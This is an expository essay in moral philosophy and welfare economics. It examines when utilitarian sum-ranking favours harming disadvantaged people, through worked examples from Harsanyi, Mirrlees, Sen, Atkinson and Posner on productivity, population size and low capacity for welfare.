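# When Utilitarian Sums Favour Harming the Disadvantaged: Productivity, Sacrifice and Preferences for Others' Suffering

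## How utilitarianism adds up welfare

Utilitarianism is the moral theory that the best act or policy is the one that produces the most total welfare, counting everyone's equally. Welfare, or utility, is how well a person's life goes. Jeremy Bentham made the theory widely known in the late eighteenth century, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick developed it in the nineteenth, and economists still use versions of it to compare taxes and benefits. It has a reputation for favouring redistribution, because a pound usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. But total welfare can also rise when someone already badly off loses, if other people gain more than that person loses.

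### Three claims in one theory

Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, split utilitarianism into three claims. Welfarism is the claim that the goodness of a state of affairs depends only on the welfare of the people in it. Sum-ranking is the claim that the better of two states of affairs is the one with the higher total of individual welfare. Consequentialism is the claim that acts, rules and institutions are right or wrong only because of the states of affairs they bring about. A person can hold one of these claims without the others. For example, a welfarist who ranks societies by the welfare of their worst-off member rejects sum-ranking.

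Accepting these claims means ignoring certain facts. A welfarist who knows how much welfare each of a hundred people has needs no further information about them, such as whether they are free or whether they stole what they own. Those facts matter only if they affect somebody's welfare. Sum-ranking then adds the hundred numbers into one total. Two people with 5 units of welfare each have the same total as one person with 10 and another with none, so the sum-ranker is indifferent between the two situations and does not care which person has the 10. Critics object that this ignores the separateness of persons, because one person's gain does not compensate another person's loss. Consequentialism extends the same indifference to conduct, so once the total is known, it does not matter who did what to whom. Sen and Williams compare people in this scheme to petrol tanks in a study of national petrol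 consumption. A utilitarian can reply that ignoring whose welfare it is amounts to impartiality, which most people want from a moral theory.

### What the units measure

Bentham measured welfare by pleasure and pain. Many later utilitarians measure it by satisfied preferences, and the most influential of them was the economist John Harsanyi. In an essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, Harsanyi argued that people often care about something other than their own feelings. For example, someone who gives a friend a present mainly wants the friend to be pleased. Harsanyi counted only a person's "true" preferences, the ones the person would have with all the relevant facts, careful reasoning and a calm state of mind.

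The two accounts differ on events that a person never hears about. Sen and Williams imagine a Mr A who would rather not read a certain book, and who wishes even more strongly that Ms B not read it. If welfare is pleasure, Mr A gains nothing from her not reading it unless he finds out. If welfare is satisfied preference, he gains whether or not he knows, and the sum favours stopping her if his wish is stronger than her wish to read it.

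On either account, adding welfare requires a common unit for different people. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes comparisons of levels, such as whether Ann is better off than Ben, from comparisons of differences, such as whether Ann would gain more from a change than Ben would lose. Sum-ranking needs only comparisons of differences. Adding ten units to every figure on Ann's scale raises every outcome's total by ten and leaves the ranking unchanged, whereas doubling every figure can change the ranking. A strict sum-ranker can therefore rank all outcomes without knowing who is worst off.

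In 1932 the economist Lionel Robbins influentially denied that comparisons of welfare between people mean anything. Harsanyi replied with the example of a spare concert ticket. Someone deciding which friend should have it will ask who would enjoy the concert most, and will usually reach an answer. He thought we do this by imagining ourselves in the other person's position, with that person's tastes and upbringing, and by assuming that people react in much the same way once we have allowed for those differences. He conceded that no observation could directly verify this assumption, but the same is true of the belief that other people have feelings at all.

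Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* also defends comparison, using a unit that the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed: the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. The economist James Mirrlees, in his chapter of Sen and Williams's collection, rejected that unit because a barely perceptible improvement in a musical performance often meant much more to him than a barely perceptible extra quantity of drink. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) points out that if each perceptible step counts the same for everybody, a more sensitive person gains more welfare from the same rise in income. The choice of unit can therefore affect who seems to be a good recipient of money.

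### Why the sum usually favours the poor

Marginal utility is the extra welfare a person gets from one more unit of a resource. It normally diminishes as the person gets more. For example, the first thousand pounds of annual income buys food, while the sixtieth buys things the person would hardly miss. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, applies this to the simplest problem of distribution, dividing a cake of fixed size. If another slice would benefit Ben more than Ann, moving a slice from Ann to Ben raises total welfare. Such transfers keep raising the total until another slice would benefit both equally.

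Suppose two people have the same capacity for welfare, and each person's welfare equals the square root of their income in thousands of pounds. This function is only an illustration, but it correctly shows each extra pound adding less welfare as income rises.

| | Richer person | Poorer person | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any transfer | £64,000 (welfare 8) | £1,000 (welfare 1) | 9 |
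| After a transfer of £15,000 | £49,000 (welfare 7) | £16,000 (welfare 4) | 11 |
| Equal incomes | £32,500 (welfare 5.7) | £32,500 (welfare 5.7) | 11.4 |

The £15,000 costs the richer person 1 unit and gives the poorer person 3. No premise about fairness enters the calculation.

Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007), in *The marginal utility of income*, estimated how fast marginal utility falls as income rises, using six surveys of reported happiness that together covered more than fifty countries between 1972 and 2005. After correcting for possible distortion in how people report their happiness, they put the elasticity at 1.24, meaning that marginal utility falls by about 1.24 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in income. At that rate, if one person has a tenth of another's income, an extra pound gives the poorer person roughly seventeen times as much welfare. The estimate depends on treating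 happiness scores as comparable between people. It describes an average relationship, so a particular poor person might not gain more than a particular rich one.

That gap matters because equal shares were best in the example only because it assumed the two people were alike. Sen calls the result "egalitarianism by serendipity". The utilitarian equalises marginal utilities, which also equalises total utilities when everyone turns resources into welfare in the same way. The example also held total income fixed. If heavy transfers lead people to work less, the utilitarian has to subtract the lost output before deciding how much to redistribute.

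### Why anyone accepts the sum

The early utilitarians gave little justification for adding up welfare. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham tells his readers to sum up the good and bad tendencies of an act and "take the balance", but gives no reason why summing is the right operation. Mill offers hardly more justification. Harsanyi gave two arguments for adding in the 1950s, and they remain the best known.

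His equal-chance argument starts from a choice between societies. Imagine choosing without knowing which person you will be, with the same chance of being each of the *n* members. To imagine being someone is to take on that person's tastes as well as circumstances. A chooser who follows expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, multiplies the utility of each position by its probability and adds the results:

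(U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

This is average utility, which gives the same ranking as total utility when the population size is fixed. The argument has three premises: that morality agrees with the preferences of such an impartial chooser, that the chooser obeys expected utility theory, and that the chooser adopts each person's own point of view.

Suppose that in one society nine people have 10 units of welfare each and the tenth has none, while in another all ten have 8. The averages are 9 and 8, so Harsanyi's chooser picks the first society and accepts a one-in-ten risk of being the person with nothing. John Rawls used a similar thought experiment, but his choosers pick the society whose worst position is best. If that position were measured by welfare, they would pick the second society. Harsanyi thought Rawls's rule was irrational because it forbids even a tiny risk to the worst-off position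 for the sake of a very large gain elsewhere.

The second argument, the aggregation theorem, comes from *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi 1955) and does not require anyone to imagine being someone else. It uses an overall ranking of risky prospects and, for each person, a ranking of how good those prospects are for them. All of these rankings must obey expected utility theory. The remaining premise is a Pareto principle: if two prospects are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall, and if one is better for someone and worse for nobody, it is better overall.

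Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show where the adding comes from. Ann and Bob may each receive a prize. In one lottery a coin toss decides whether both of them win or neither does. In another, the toss decides which of the two wins. Each person has an even chance either way, so the lotteries are equally good for Ann and equally good for Bob, and by the Pareto principle they are equally good overall. Write V for overall value on the scale that expected utility theory provides:

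½V(both) + ½V(neither) = ½V(Ann only) + ½V(Bob only)

If V(neither), the value of neither Ann nor Bob getting a prize, is set at zero, then V(both) equals V(Ann only) plus V(Bob only). The overall ranking must match Ann's own ranking when only her fortunes change, and Bob's when only his change, so in general overall value is a weighted sum of individual utilities.

An egalitarian will object to the first step, because in one lottery Ann and Bob fare equally well however the coin falls, while in the other, one of them is bound to end up worse off than the other. Greaves accepts that someone who values equality for its own sake has a principled reason to reject this form of the Pareto principle. But slight violations of it do not help much, because according to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), they still produce something close to a weighted sum.

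The theorem also does not determine how much weight each person gets. Harsanyi added a requirement to treat everyone symmetrically, and Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, obtain equal weights by scoring each person's worst alternative 0 and best alternative 1. They borrow an example in which four children would each have 1,001 toys instead of 1,000 if a fifth child died of a curable illness. A majority vote favours the extra toys. If one toy is worth a thousandth of the distance between a child's best and worst alternatives, the four gain 0.004 in total and the fifth loses nearly 1, so the sum favours the cure. It would favour the toys if a little over a thousand children each gained one.

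Sen objects that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem come from preferences among gambles and need not measure amounts of welfare. If each person's utility is the square root of their welfare, two people with 5 units of welfare each have a total utility of 4.47, while one person with 10 and another with none have a total of 3.16. The theorem then supports prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more the worse off the person who receives it. Greaves replies that "welfare" had no settled numerical meaning before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to define its unit by preferences among gambles. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen on the narrow point that, if welfare does have its own measure, utilitarianism needs a further premise, namely that a 50–50 chance of doubling one's welfare or losing all of it is exactly as good as keeping what one has. Few people would accept that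 about their own lives. Harsanyi's case for adding up welfare with no extra weight for the badly off is therefore weaker than his strong case for adding up some quantity.

### Low output, low conversion and low usefulness

The complaint that utilitarians would sacrifice the least productive people conflates three traits. Productivity in the ordinary sense is how much a person's work produces in a given time. Conversion is how much welfare a person gets from a given amount of resources. Social usefulness is how much a person's survival benefits other people. In Mirrlees's example, two castaways share a boat with a single oar, and they may be wise to give most of the food to the one who rows.

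The traits need not go together. Someone too ill to work may enjoy a good meal as much as anyone, and a brilliant engineer may be very hard to please. A badly paid mother may be the one person her children cannot do without. The traits also affect the sum in different ways. Output affects how much there is to distribute, usefulness affects the welfare of third parties, and conversion affects marginal utilities. If the poorer person in the table got only a quarter as much welfare from every level of income, the £15,000 would bring a gain of 0.75 against a loss of 1, so the transfer would reduce total welfare.

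Antagonistic preferences raise a separate problem. These are preferences that someone else be worse off, held for their own sake, as in sadism, spite, malice and some envy. Wanting to win a race is not antagonistic merely because the other runners must lose, and neither is Mr A's wish to keep the book from Ms B if he thinks it would harm her. Neither of Harsanyi's arguments, as stated, excludes antagonistic preferences, and he used a separate rule to exclude them. Without such a rule, a tormentor's satisfaction counts towards the total alongside the victim's pain. We therefore need to settle when the sum favours harming people who are already disadvantaged, and how to treat welfare that comes from another person's harm.

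## When low output counts against a person

In the simplest case, a theory that adds up welfare favours people who produce little. Mirrlees, in his chapter of Sen and Williams's collection, imagines a society of two people, Tom and Dick, who would get the same welfare from the same income and leisure. They differ only in that Tom produces twice as much per hour of work. If a government knows this and maximises total welfare, Tom works longer than Dick, receives a smaller income and ends up worse off.

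### Tom and Dick

For example, suppose Tom and Dick each have welfare equal to ln(consumption) + ln(leisure), where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit of consumption or leisure adds less welfare than the last. Each man has one unit of time to divide between work and leisure. Working full time, Tom would produce 2 units of output and Dick would produce 1. If each man keeps what he produces, each does best by working half the time, so Tom consumes 1 unit and Dick consumes 0.5.

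Now let a government choose for both. If neither man ever rested, they would produce 3 units between them. Every unit of Tom's leisure uses up 2 of those units, and every unit of Dick's uses up 1, so the government's budget is:

Tom's consumption + Dick's consumption + 2 × Tom's leisure + Dick's leisure = 3

Total welfare is the sum of four logarithms, and it is highest when the government spends the same amount, 0.75, on each of the four items. Both men then consume 0.75. Dick gets 0.75 units of leisure, but the same spending buys Tom only 0.375, because his time costs twice as much.

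The table compares this plan with three others. It adds 2 to each man's welfare to keep the figures positive, which does not change the ranking. The text below explains the last two rows.

| Arrangement | Tom's consumption and leisure | Dick's consumption and leisure | Tom's welfare | Dick's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps what he makes | 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.31 | 0.61 | 1.92 |
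| Highest total with full information | 0.75 and 0.375 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.42 | 2.16 |
| Highest total if Tom may not be worse off than Dick | 0.88 and 0.44 | 0.62 and 0.62 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 2.10 |
| Highest total if the government sees only output | 0.92 and 0.46 | 0.52 and 0.64 | 1.14 | 0.90 | 2.04 |

The higher total welfare comes from moving consumption to Dick and work to Tom, not from higher output, since the pair produce 1.5 units in each of the first two rows. The two incomes are equal here because, under this welfare function, an extra unit of consumption adds the same welfare however much leisure a person has. If people with more leisure gained more from extra consumption, Dick's income would exceed Tom's, as in Mirrlees's own statement of the result.

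The result becomes more extreme as Dick's productivity falls. If he can produce nothing, then by the same method each man consumes two-thirds of a unit, Tom keeps a third of his time, and Dick keeps all of his. Dick's welfare rises to 1.59, so he is better off than when he could do some work.

Mirrlees recognises the old principle "From each according to his ability, to each according to his need" and accepts that utilitarianism can recommend very radical redistribution, but he does not think this counts against the theory. He writes that he had no prior intuitions about the problem, and that a valuable moral theory ought to surprise us sometimes. If we instinctively reject its conclusion, he thinks we should check whether the argument left something out. Tom might object that it ignores his consent, since he works five-eighths of his time and Dick works a quarter only because Tom is better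 at his job. This is again an objection from the separateness of persons, made here on behalf of the talented person.

### Hidden ability and the single oar

The full-information plan has a practical weakness because Tom can pretend to be as unproductive as Dick. Dick produces 0.25 units under that plan. Tom could produce that in an eighth of his time, collect Dick's income of 0.75 and rest for the remainder of the day.

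Mirrlees considers two ways of dealing with this. If the government requires only that Tom be no worse off than Dick, so that he has no reason to hide his ability, the best plan gives them equal welfare, though Tom still works more. Mirrlees thinks this is the most likely way for utilitarianism to recommend equality. If the government can tell the men apart only by what they choose to produce, it must meet a stronger requirement, that Tom prefer his own work and income to producing Dick's amount for Dick's income. The government then has to pay Tom more and make Dick's position less tempting, which can leave the more productive man with higher welfare.

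In the example he does, by 1.14 to 0.90. Dick's low output counts against him, although nobody values his welfare less than Tom's. He is still much better off than he would be with no redistribution, but the need for incentives removes about half the possible gain in total welfare. The problem is smaller when a person's inability to work is easy to observe and hard to fake. Some disabilities are like this, but a disability may also affect how much welfare a person gets from a given income, which in the example is the same for Tom and Dick.

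Low output can also count against a person when goods are needed to produce more goods, as with Mirrlees's two castaways and their single oar. Suppose that eating another ration would give the oarsman 2 units of welfare and help him bring the boat to land sooner, which is worth 1 unit to each castaway. The total gain is 4 units, so the passenger should get the ration only if he is hungry enough to gain more than that from eating it. The passenger may be just as strong as the oarsman, and just as fond of rowing. He goes hungry because food adds less to their combined welfare when he eats it. Over a long voyage they could take turns rowing, but that would not help someone who can never row.

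### When a person's absence raises the total

Dick survives under every plan in the table. The government is only deciding how to divide work and goods between two people who exist either way. Productivity matters more when the number of people can change.

The zero point on the welfare scale also matters. Adding ten units to all of Ann's figures leaves the ranking unchanged only if she exists in every outcome. If she is alive in one outcome and dead in another, the ten units appear in only one of the totals. A utilitarian therefore has to decide what level of welfare makes a life just worth living, and call that level zero.

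Take a large society in which everyone consumes the same amount, *c*, and gets welfare u(*c*) from it. One member produces *y*. If that person disappears, the others lose *y* but no longer have to provide *c*, so they have *c* − *y* more to share. Each of them gets so little of it that marginal utility, written u′(*c*), hardly changes. Their combined gain is therefore *c* − *y* times marginal utility. Against this stands the welfare the missing person would have had. Removing the person raises the total when:

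(*c* − *y*) × u′(*c*) > u(*c*)

Under this condition, someone whose life is worth living is safe if they produce at least as much as they consume, but may not be if they produce less. Suppose that welfare is ln(*c*/*c*₀), where *c*₀ is the consumption at which life is just worth living. Marginal utility is then 1/*c*, so the others gain 1 unit of welfare if the missing person produced nothing, and half a unit if the person produced half of what they consumed.

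| Everyone's consumption | Welfare lost with the person | Others' gain if the person produced nothing | Others' gain if the person produced half their consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × *c*₀ | 0.41 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 × *c*₀ | 0.69 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 × *c*₀ | 1.10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 20 × *c*₀ | 3.00 | 1 | 0.5 |

Removing a person who produces nothing raises the total whenever consumption is below about 2.72 times *c*₀. For a person who produces half of what they consume, the threshold is about 1.65 times *c*₀. Between *c*₀ and these thresholds, the person has a life worth living and has done nothing wrong.

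The condition depends only on the future. A retired nurse's forty years of work do not count, because her death would not undo them. A ten-year-old produces nothing now but may produce a great deal later, so *y* should be read as average output over the rest of a person's life. The people most at risk are therefore those who are permanently unable to work or have retired.

But removing them raises total welfare only where nearly everyone is poor. Suppose a person produces nothing and consumes twice *c*₀ in a country where everyone else consumes twenty times *c*₀. Removing this person would give the others 0.1 units of welfare and destroy 0.69. Removing an idle rich person is more likely to raise the total. Suppose someone produces nothing and consumes twenty times *c*₀ while everyone else consumes five times *c*₀. Removal would give the others 4 units and destroy 3, for a net gain of 1. But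 a tax that brought the rich person down to everyone else's level would give the others 3 units and cost the rich person 1.39, for a net gain of about 1.6. Utilitarianism requires the best available act, so it does not support killing this person when the tax is available.

The thresholds also depend on the shape of the welfare function. If welfare is the square root of consumption, and life is worth living at any consumption above zero, the others never gain more than half of what the missing person loses, so removing someone never raises the total. If marginal utility falls faster than under logarithmic welfare, the threshold moves down towards *c*₀. With the elasticity of 1.24 that Layard, Mayraz and Nickell estimated from happiness surveys, the threshold for a person who produces nothing is about 2.45 times *c*₀, and with an elasticity of 2 it is exactly twice *c*₀. These calculations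 extend the curve down to a standard of living at which life is barely worthwhile, and an average from happiness surveys is weak evidence of its shape there.

### Grief, fear and precedent

The condition also ignores a killing's effects on other people, apart from the resources it frees. Friends and relatives grieve, and others fear they will be next. Officials who have once decided that a group costs too much may do so again with worse information.

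A little grief or fear among other people would reverse this result. At twice *c*₀, removing a person who produces nothing raises the total by only 0.31 units. One bereaved parent could lose that much, and so could a thousand neighbours between them if each became very slightly more anxious. Any real policy of killing unproductive people would cause far more fear than this, and a utilitarian can oppose it for that reason with great confidence.

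That defence is weakest for the people who most need it, such as someone with no family whose death would look natural and so cause little grief or fear. It also gives an odd account of why the killing would be wrong, since most of us think the main objection is the victim's own. The utilitarian does count the victim's lost welfare, but in a poor enough society the welfare others gain from extra consumption outweighs it.

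Using average instead of total welfare makes matters worse if the average covers only the people who remain. Removing anyone who consumes more than they produce then leaves more for everyone else and raises the average, however rich the society is. Maskin, in *Commentary on Partha Dasgupta's Birth and Death*, points out a related absurdity in theories of population size. If each additional worker adds less output than the one before, average welfare is highest when the population shrinks towards zero. Including everyone who has ever lived avoids rewarding murder, because the victim's shortened life stays in the average. But this fixes the number of people, so the average ranks outcomes in the same way as the total and the original condition applies again.

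### The same rule for the size of a population

Economists used this inequality to ask how many people there should be long before anyone applied it to killing. Sidgwick wrote in 1874 that if additional people would be happy on the whole, we should weigh their happiness against the happiness everyone else loses by making room for them. In 1955 the economist James Meade allowed for what the additional people would produce. Atkinson (2012), in *Optimum population, welfare economics, and inequality*, gives the resulting Sidgwick–Meade rule. The world has too many people if average welfare is less than marginal utility multiplied by the difference between what an additional person consumes and what that person adds to output. This is the removal condition with *y* as the additional person's output.

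Maskin sets out the problem behind the rule, which the economist Partha Dasgupta calls the Genesis Problem. An outside observer, like God before the creation, chooses the number of people, *N*. Total output depends on *N* and on a fixed stock of natural resources, everyone gets an equal share, and the observer maximises *N* times the welfare of each person. An additional person adds their own welfare to the total and increases output, but reduces everyone else's share if they consume more than the output they add. The observer should stop adding people when the welfare of one more person would only equal the welfare everyone else would lose.

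Atkinson uses logarithmic utility and sets the neutral level at $1.25 a day, then the United Nations' line for extreme poverty. With total consumption fixed, the best population is one where everyone consumes $3.40 a day, or 2.72 times the neutral level. World average consumption was more than seven times that. If the world's consumption were shared equally, the rule would therefore favour a much larger population and would not support removing anyone. Atkinson makes clear that $1.25 was chosen for convenience, and a lower neutral level would strengthen the conclusion.

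He also shows that bending the curve of the welfare function in a suitable place can make any population, however small, come out as the best. Dasgupta's *Birth and Death* describes the opposite tendency, in which greater aversion to risk and inequality in living standards brings the ideal standard of living closer to the level at which life is barely worth living. The thresholds in the removal case fall for the same reason. When marginal utility drops quickly, a little more consumption for people who already have enough does not make up for the loss of a whole person's welfare. Critics of total utilitarianism usually find this tendency repugnant because it recommends huge populations with low welfare, but it also protects people who produce nothing.

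The rule is much easier to accept for births than for deaths. A couple who decide against a third child have not harmed that child, whereas a person who is killed loses the rest of their life. Dasgupta (1988) argues in *Lives and well-being* that non-existence is not a state a person can be in, so choosing how many people will exist differs in kind from choosing among outcomes for the same people. Strict total utilitarianism compares only totals, so it treats a shortfall of 0.69 units the same whether someone died or was never born.

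Critical-level utilitarianism, a revision of the theory that Atkinson also discusses, subtracts a fixed amount for each person before adding, so creating somebody improves the world only if that person's welfare exceeds the fixed amount. This makes additional births harder to justify. It need not make killing easier to justify, provided the theory counts whole lives, because the victim has already existed and the subtraction applies whether they die at forty or at eighty.

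### Killing and replacing people

In the cases so far, nobody replaces the person who dies. Many philosophers have thought total utilitarianism more vulnerable when somebody does. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, quotes the philosopher Dale Jamieson's 1984 statement of the objection, which is that a utilitarian cannot object to painlessly killing everyone now alive if they are replaced by equally happy people who would not otherwise have lived. In another version, which Knutsson credits to David Pearce, somebody kills all the inhabitants of a paradise with no suffering and replaces them with beings whose total welfare is slightly higher. Total utilitarianism implies that this person acts rightly.

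The possibility of replacement does not by itself remove the protection that unproductive people have in a rich society. Suppose that everyone consumes twenty times *c*₀, and that a person who produces nothing could be replaced by an equally happy person who produces as much as they consume. The number of happy lives would stay the same, and the others would gain 1 unit of welfare because they would no longer support anyone. But welcoming the new person and keeping the old one would be better still, since compared with replacement it leaves the others with 1 unit less and preserves 3 units of the old person's welfare. Replacement can be better than keeping both people only if the removal condition holds anyway, or if something prevents both of them from existing.

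Sometimes there is a limit on how many individuals can be added. A barn holds a limited number of animals, and parents may want only one more child. Knutsson mentions killing farm animals and killing infants as familiar cases in the debate. In the examples about the whole world, the killer must choose between the present population and its successors by stipulation. That is a fair way to test a principle, but the objection therefore does not show that utilitarians should want to replace unproductive people in ordinary circumstances.

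Knutsson considers several utilitarian replies to smaller cases of killing. Some accept the conclusion and try to make it look less terrible. The Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö has written warmly of a future in which wiser and happier beings take our place, though Knutsson notes that he may have a peaceful and gradual change in mind. Knutsson replies that killing is least objectionable when it prevents something worse, such as when a police officer shoots someone about to murder others. Creating additional happiness does not seem to him a good enough reason to kill.

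Another reply is that such killing would almost never be the best act in practice, because an attempt might fail and people who want to achieve anything have strong reasons to cooperate with those who disagree with them. Knutsson accepts that these considerations carry weight, but they only make the killing unlikely to be right. A defender might also say that a good utilitarian would develop habits and rules that forbid murder, as R. M. Hare's two-level theory recommends. Knutsson answers that the killing would still be right by utilitarianism's own standard if it produced the greatest total. He adds that the best dispositions for a dictator or president, who may face enormous stakes, could differ from those for everyone else.

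Knutsson has a stake in the argument because he is defending negative utilitarianism, which aims only to minimise suffering, against the charge that it would approve of painlessly destroying the world. His main claim is that traditional utilitarians cannot use this charge as a reason to prefer their own theory, because it faces an equally serious one. That claim could be true even if both theories are wrong.

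Utilitarians could instead give less weight to people who do not yet exist. According to Maskin, Dasgupta argues that the present generation may do this when it decides how many people to create. If future people's welfare counted for half, replacing existing people would raise the weighted total only if their replacements had more than twice their welfare, other things being equal. But this change would not protect the nonproducer in a poor society, because the people who gain from that person's death are already alive and their welfare counts in full.

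### Wealth maximisation

Wealth maximisation justifies abandoning unproductive people much more readily than utilitarianism does, though the two are easy to confuse because both add up benefits. In *The Economics of Justice* (1981), the American legal scholar Richard Posner proposed that law should maximise wealth, measured by what people are willing to pay. Willingness to pay depends on having money. If a man with no income needs a medicine to survive and a rich man would pay £50 for it to treat a mild rash, giving it to the rich man creates more wealth.

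Hammond (1982), in *The Economics of Justice and the Criterion of Wealth Maximization*, quotes Posner's statement that people who cannot earn a minimum decent living are "entitled to no say in the allocation of resources" unless someone with wealth cares about them. Under this view, a person born with a severe mental disability, whose net product was negative, would have no right to support. Posner admitted that this "grates on modern sensibilities", but he saw no way to avoid it that was consistent with any major ethical system.

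Posner was wrong about utilitarianism. When Dick produces nothing, a government that maximises total welfare gives him as much to consume as Tom. A wealth maximiser gives him nothing unless Tom or somebody else with money is willing to pay for it. Hammond, an economist, makes the same point more briefly and adds that theories such as Harsanyi's and Rawls's are also more sensitive than Posner's. Posner objected to asking what people would choose if they did not know who they would be, because that method "opens the door to the claims of the nonproductive". Anyone who might turn out to be unable to work will want some provision for people who cannot. Harsanyi's equal-chance argument for the utilitarian sum includes those claims from the start.

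Posner also wrote that the right number of sheep depends on where the marginal product of keeping them equals the marginal cost. Hammond applies this rule to people and concludes that those who have outlived their usefulness, and cannot persuade anybody to look after them, must be "slaughtered or left to die" like old sheep. That they would be left to die follows directly from what Posner says about support. It is less certain that they would be slaughtered, because Posner's system includes rights, and anyone who wants to harm a person with rights has to pay whatever compensation the victim demands. As Hammond says, this protects only those who can exercise their rights, and young children may depend on callous parents.

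The removal condition shows exactly where the two theories part. In a society of equals, a wealth maximiser who treated people as Posner treats sheep, and who found nobody willing to pay for their support, would keep a person only if *y* is at least *c*. Dividing the utilitarian condition by marginal utility shows that a utilitarian keeps the person if:

*y* + u(*c*)/u′(*c*) ≥ *c*

The additional term is the value of the person's own life to that person, expressed in units of consumption. With the logarithm, it is already 1.61 times *c* when everyone consumes five times *c*₀. This is well above the *c* that a person consumes, which justifies supporting even someone who produces nothing. The term falls to zero as consumption approaches *c*₀, where the two rules agree.

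From the mid-1980s, Posner no longer treated wealth maximisation as a complete guide. The additional term in the utilitarian sum has a weakness too, because its size depends on how much welfare the person gets from what they consume.

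## People who get less welfare from the same resources

Maximising total welfare can disadvantage a person who gets little welfare from what they consume, even when everyone survives and nobody works harder than anyone else. Sen made this case against utilitarianism in his 1973 book *On Economic Inequality* and again in *Equality of What?*, where he imagines two people sharing a fixed income. One has a disability and gets half as much welfare from any given amount as the other, a "pleasure-wizard". A utilitarian gives the pleasure-wizard more income, so the disabled person has less income and also gets less welfare from each unit of it.

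### Dividing ten units

Suppose Ann is disabled, Ben is not, and they have 10 units of income to share. Ben's welfare is 2√*x*, where *x* is his income, and Ann's is √*x*, where *x* is hers. Total welfare is highest when a small increase in income would benefit either of them equally, which happens when Ben has four times Ann's income.

| Division | Ann's income and welfare | Ben's income and welfare | Total welfare |
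|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 2 and 1.41 | 8 and 5.66 | 7.07 |
| Equal incomes | 5 and 2.24 | 5 and 4.47 | 6.71 |
| Equal welfare | 8 and 2.83 | 2 and 2.83 | 5.66 |

Compared with equal incomes, the utilitarian division raises total welfare by about 5 per cent and reduces Ann's welfare by more than a third.

The square root makes the division unusually lopsided. Mirrlees admits in a footnote to his chapter in Sen and Williams's collection that the square root implies far too much tolerance of inequality on almost any reasonable view. He mentions minus the reciprocal of the square of consumption as a less elegant alternative. If welfare follows that curve, and Ann gains half as much as Ben from an extra unit at any given income, she gets 4.4 units out of 10. With the elasticity of 1.24 that Layard, Mayraz and Nickell estimated, she gets 3.6. Ann gets less than Ben under any curve if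 her marginal utility is lower than his at every income.

### Low welfare and low marginal utility

A disability can lower someone's total welfare without lowering the welfare they get from an extra pound. Sum-ranking allocates income according to marginal utility, so being badly off does not by itself reduce a person's share. The table gives three possibilities, with Ben's welfare still 2√*x*.

| Effect of Ann's disability | Ann's welfare | Ann's welfare when both have 5 units | Ann's share when the total is highest |
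|---|---|---|---|
| It halves what she gets from any income | √*x* | 2.24 | 2 |
| It lowers her welfare by a fixed amount | 2√*x* − 1 | 3.47 | 5 |
| It uses up her first 3 units of income | 2√(*x* − 3) | 2.83 | 6.5 |

Ben has 4.47 units of welfare when they share the income equally, so Ann is worse off than him in all three cases. If her disability causes constant pain that money cannot relieve, the utilitarian gives her the same income as Ben and no compensation. If she instead has to pay for a wheelchair and a carer, she gets more than Ben, and they end up equally well off.

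Sen accepts all this. His objection is that utilitarianism worsens the position of people who are both badly off and have low marginal utility. He does not claim that everyone who is badly off has low marginal utility, or that disabled people in general do.

He also insists that the units must describe how people actually fare. Someone could avoid the result by saying that Ann's income has a high "marginal utility" because it matters more morally. But then the sum would only record moral judgments already made, and we could no longer use utilitarianism to decide how to divide anything.

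### Sen's Weak Equity Axiom

In 1973 Sen turned his objection into a principle, the Weak Equity Axiom. It applies when one person would be worse off than another at every level of income if both had the same amount. According to Matsuyama's *Equality of Capabilities and the Weak Equity Axiom*, the original version requires the worse-off person to receive more income than the other. In *Rawls versus Bentham* (1974), Sen weakened this to require only that the worse-off person receive no less.

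Utilitarianism violates even the weaker version. If Ann's welfare is a fixed fraction of Ben's at every income, her marginal utility is lower than his when their incomes are equal. Marginal utility falls as income rises, so equalising their marginal utilities, as utilitarianism requires, means giving Ben more. Dividing the income equally always satisfies the weaker version and requires no information about welfare.

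The axiom seems reasonable when Ann gets half as much welfare as Ben from the same income. Suppose instead that she gets only a hundredth as much, so her welfare is 0.02√*x*. Maximising the sum gives her a thousandth of a unit of income, while the axiom requires that she get at least 5 units. Raising her income from the first amount to 5 units lowers Ben's welfare by 1.85 units and raises hers by 0.044, so Ben loses about 42 times what she gains. If she got a hundredth as much welfare again from the same income, he would lose more than 4,000 times what she gains. The ratio has no upper limit, because the axiom depends on who is worse off and not on how much the income would help them.

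A defender can point out that the weaker version never requires more than equal shares. In a society of a million people with an average of 5 units each, nobody would notice what they lost by giving Ann an equal share, although their combined loss would still be about fifty times her gain. Equalising welfare would be far more demanding. If Ann and Ben were the only two people, it would give Ann 9.999 of the 10 units and leave both with almost no welfare.

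By 1979 Sen had conceded that the axiom was "unnecessarily demanding", and he credited the philosopher James Griffin with a telling critique of it. But his case against sum-ranking does not depend on the axiom. If Ann gets 3 units instead of 2 in the original example, she gains 0.32 units of welfare, Ben loses 0.37, and the total falls by 0.05. Anyone who thinks this is an improvement, because Ann is so much worse off than Ben, rejects sum-ranking. They need not think that her claim always takes priority, and they can still refuse to give her half the income when she would get almost nothing from it.

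### Mirrlees's reply

Mirrlees replies to Sen that a utilitarian has no difficulty giving resources to others instead of to a person in a permanent coma, whom further resources could not help. He thinks that, by continuity, a utilitarian must also be prepared to give rather little to someone whose capacity for enjoyment is very low, such as a person conscious for only a minute a day. He would allocate resources to himself in that way if he were in that state, so he takes the same view about other people.

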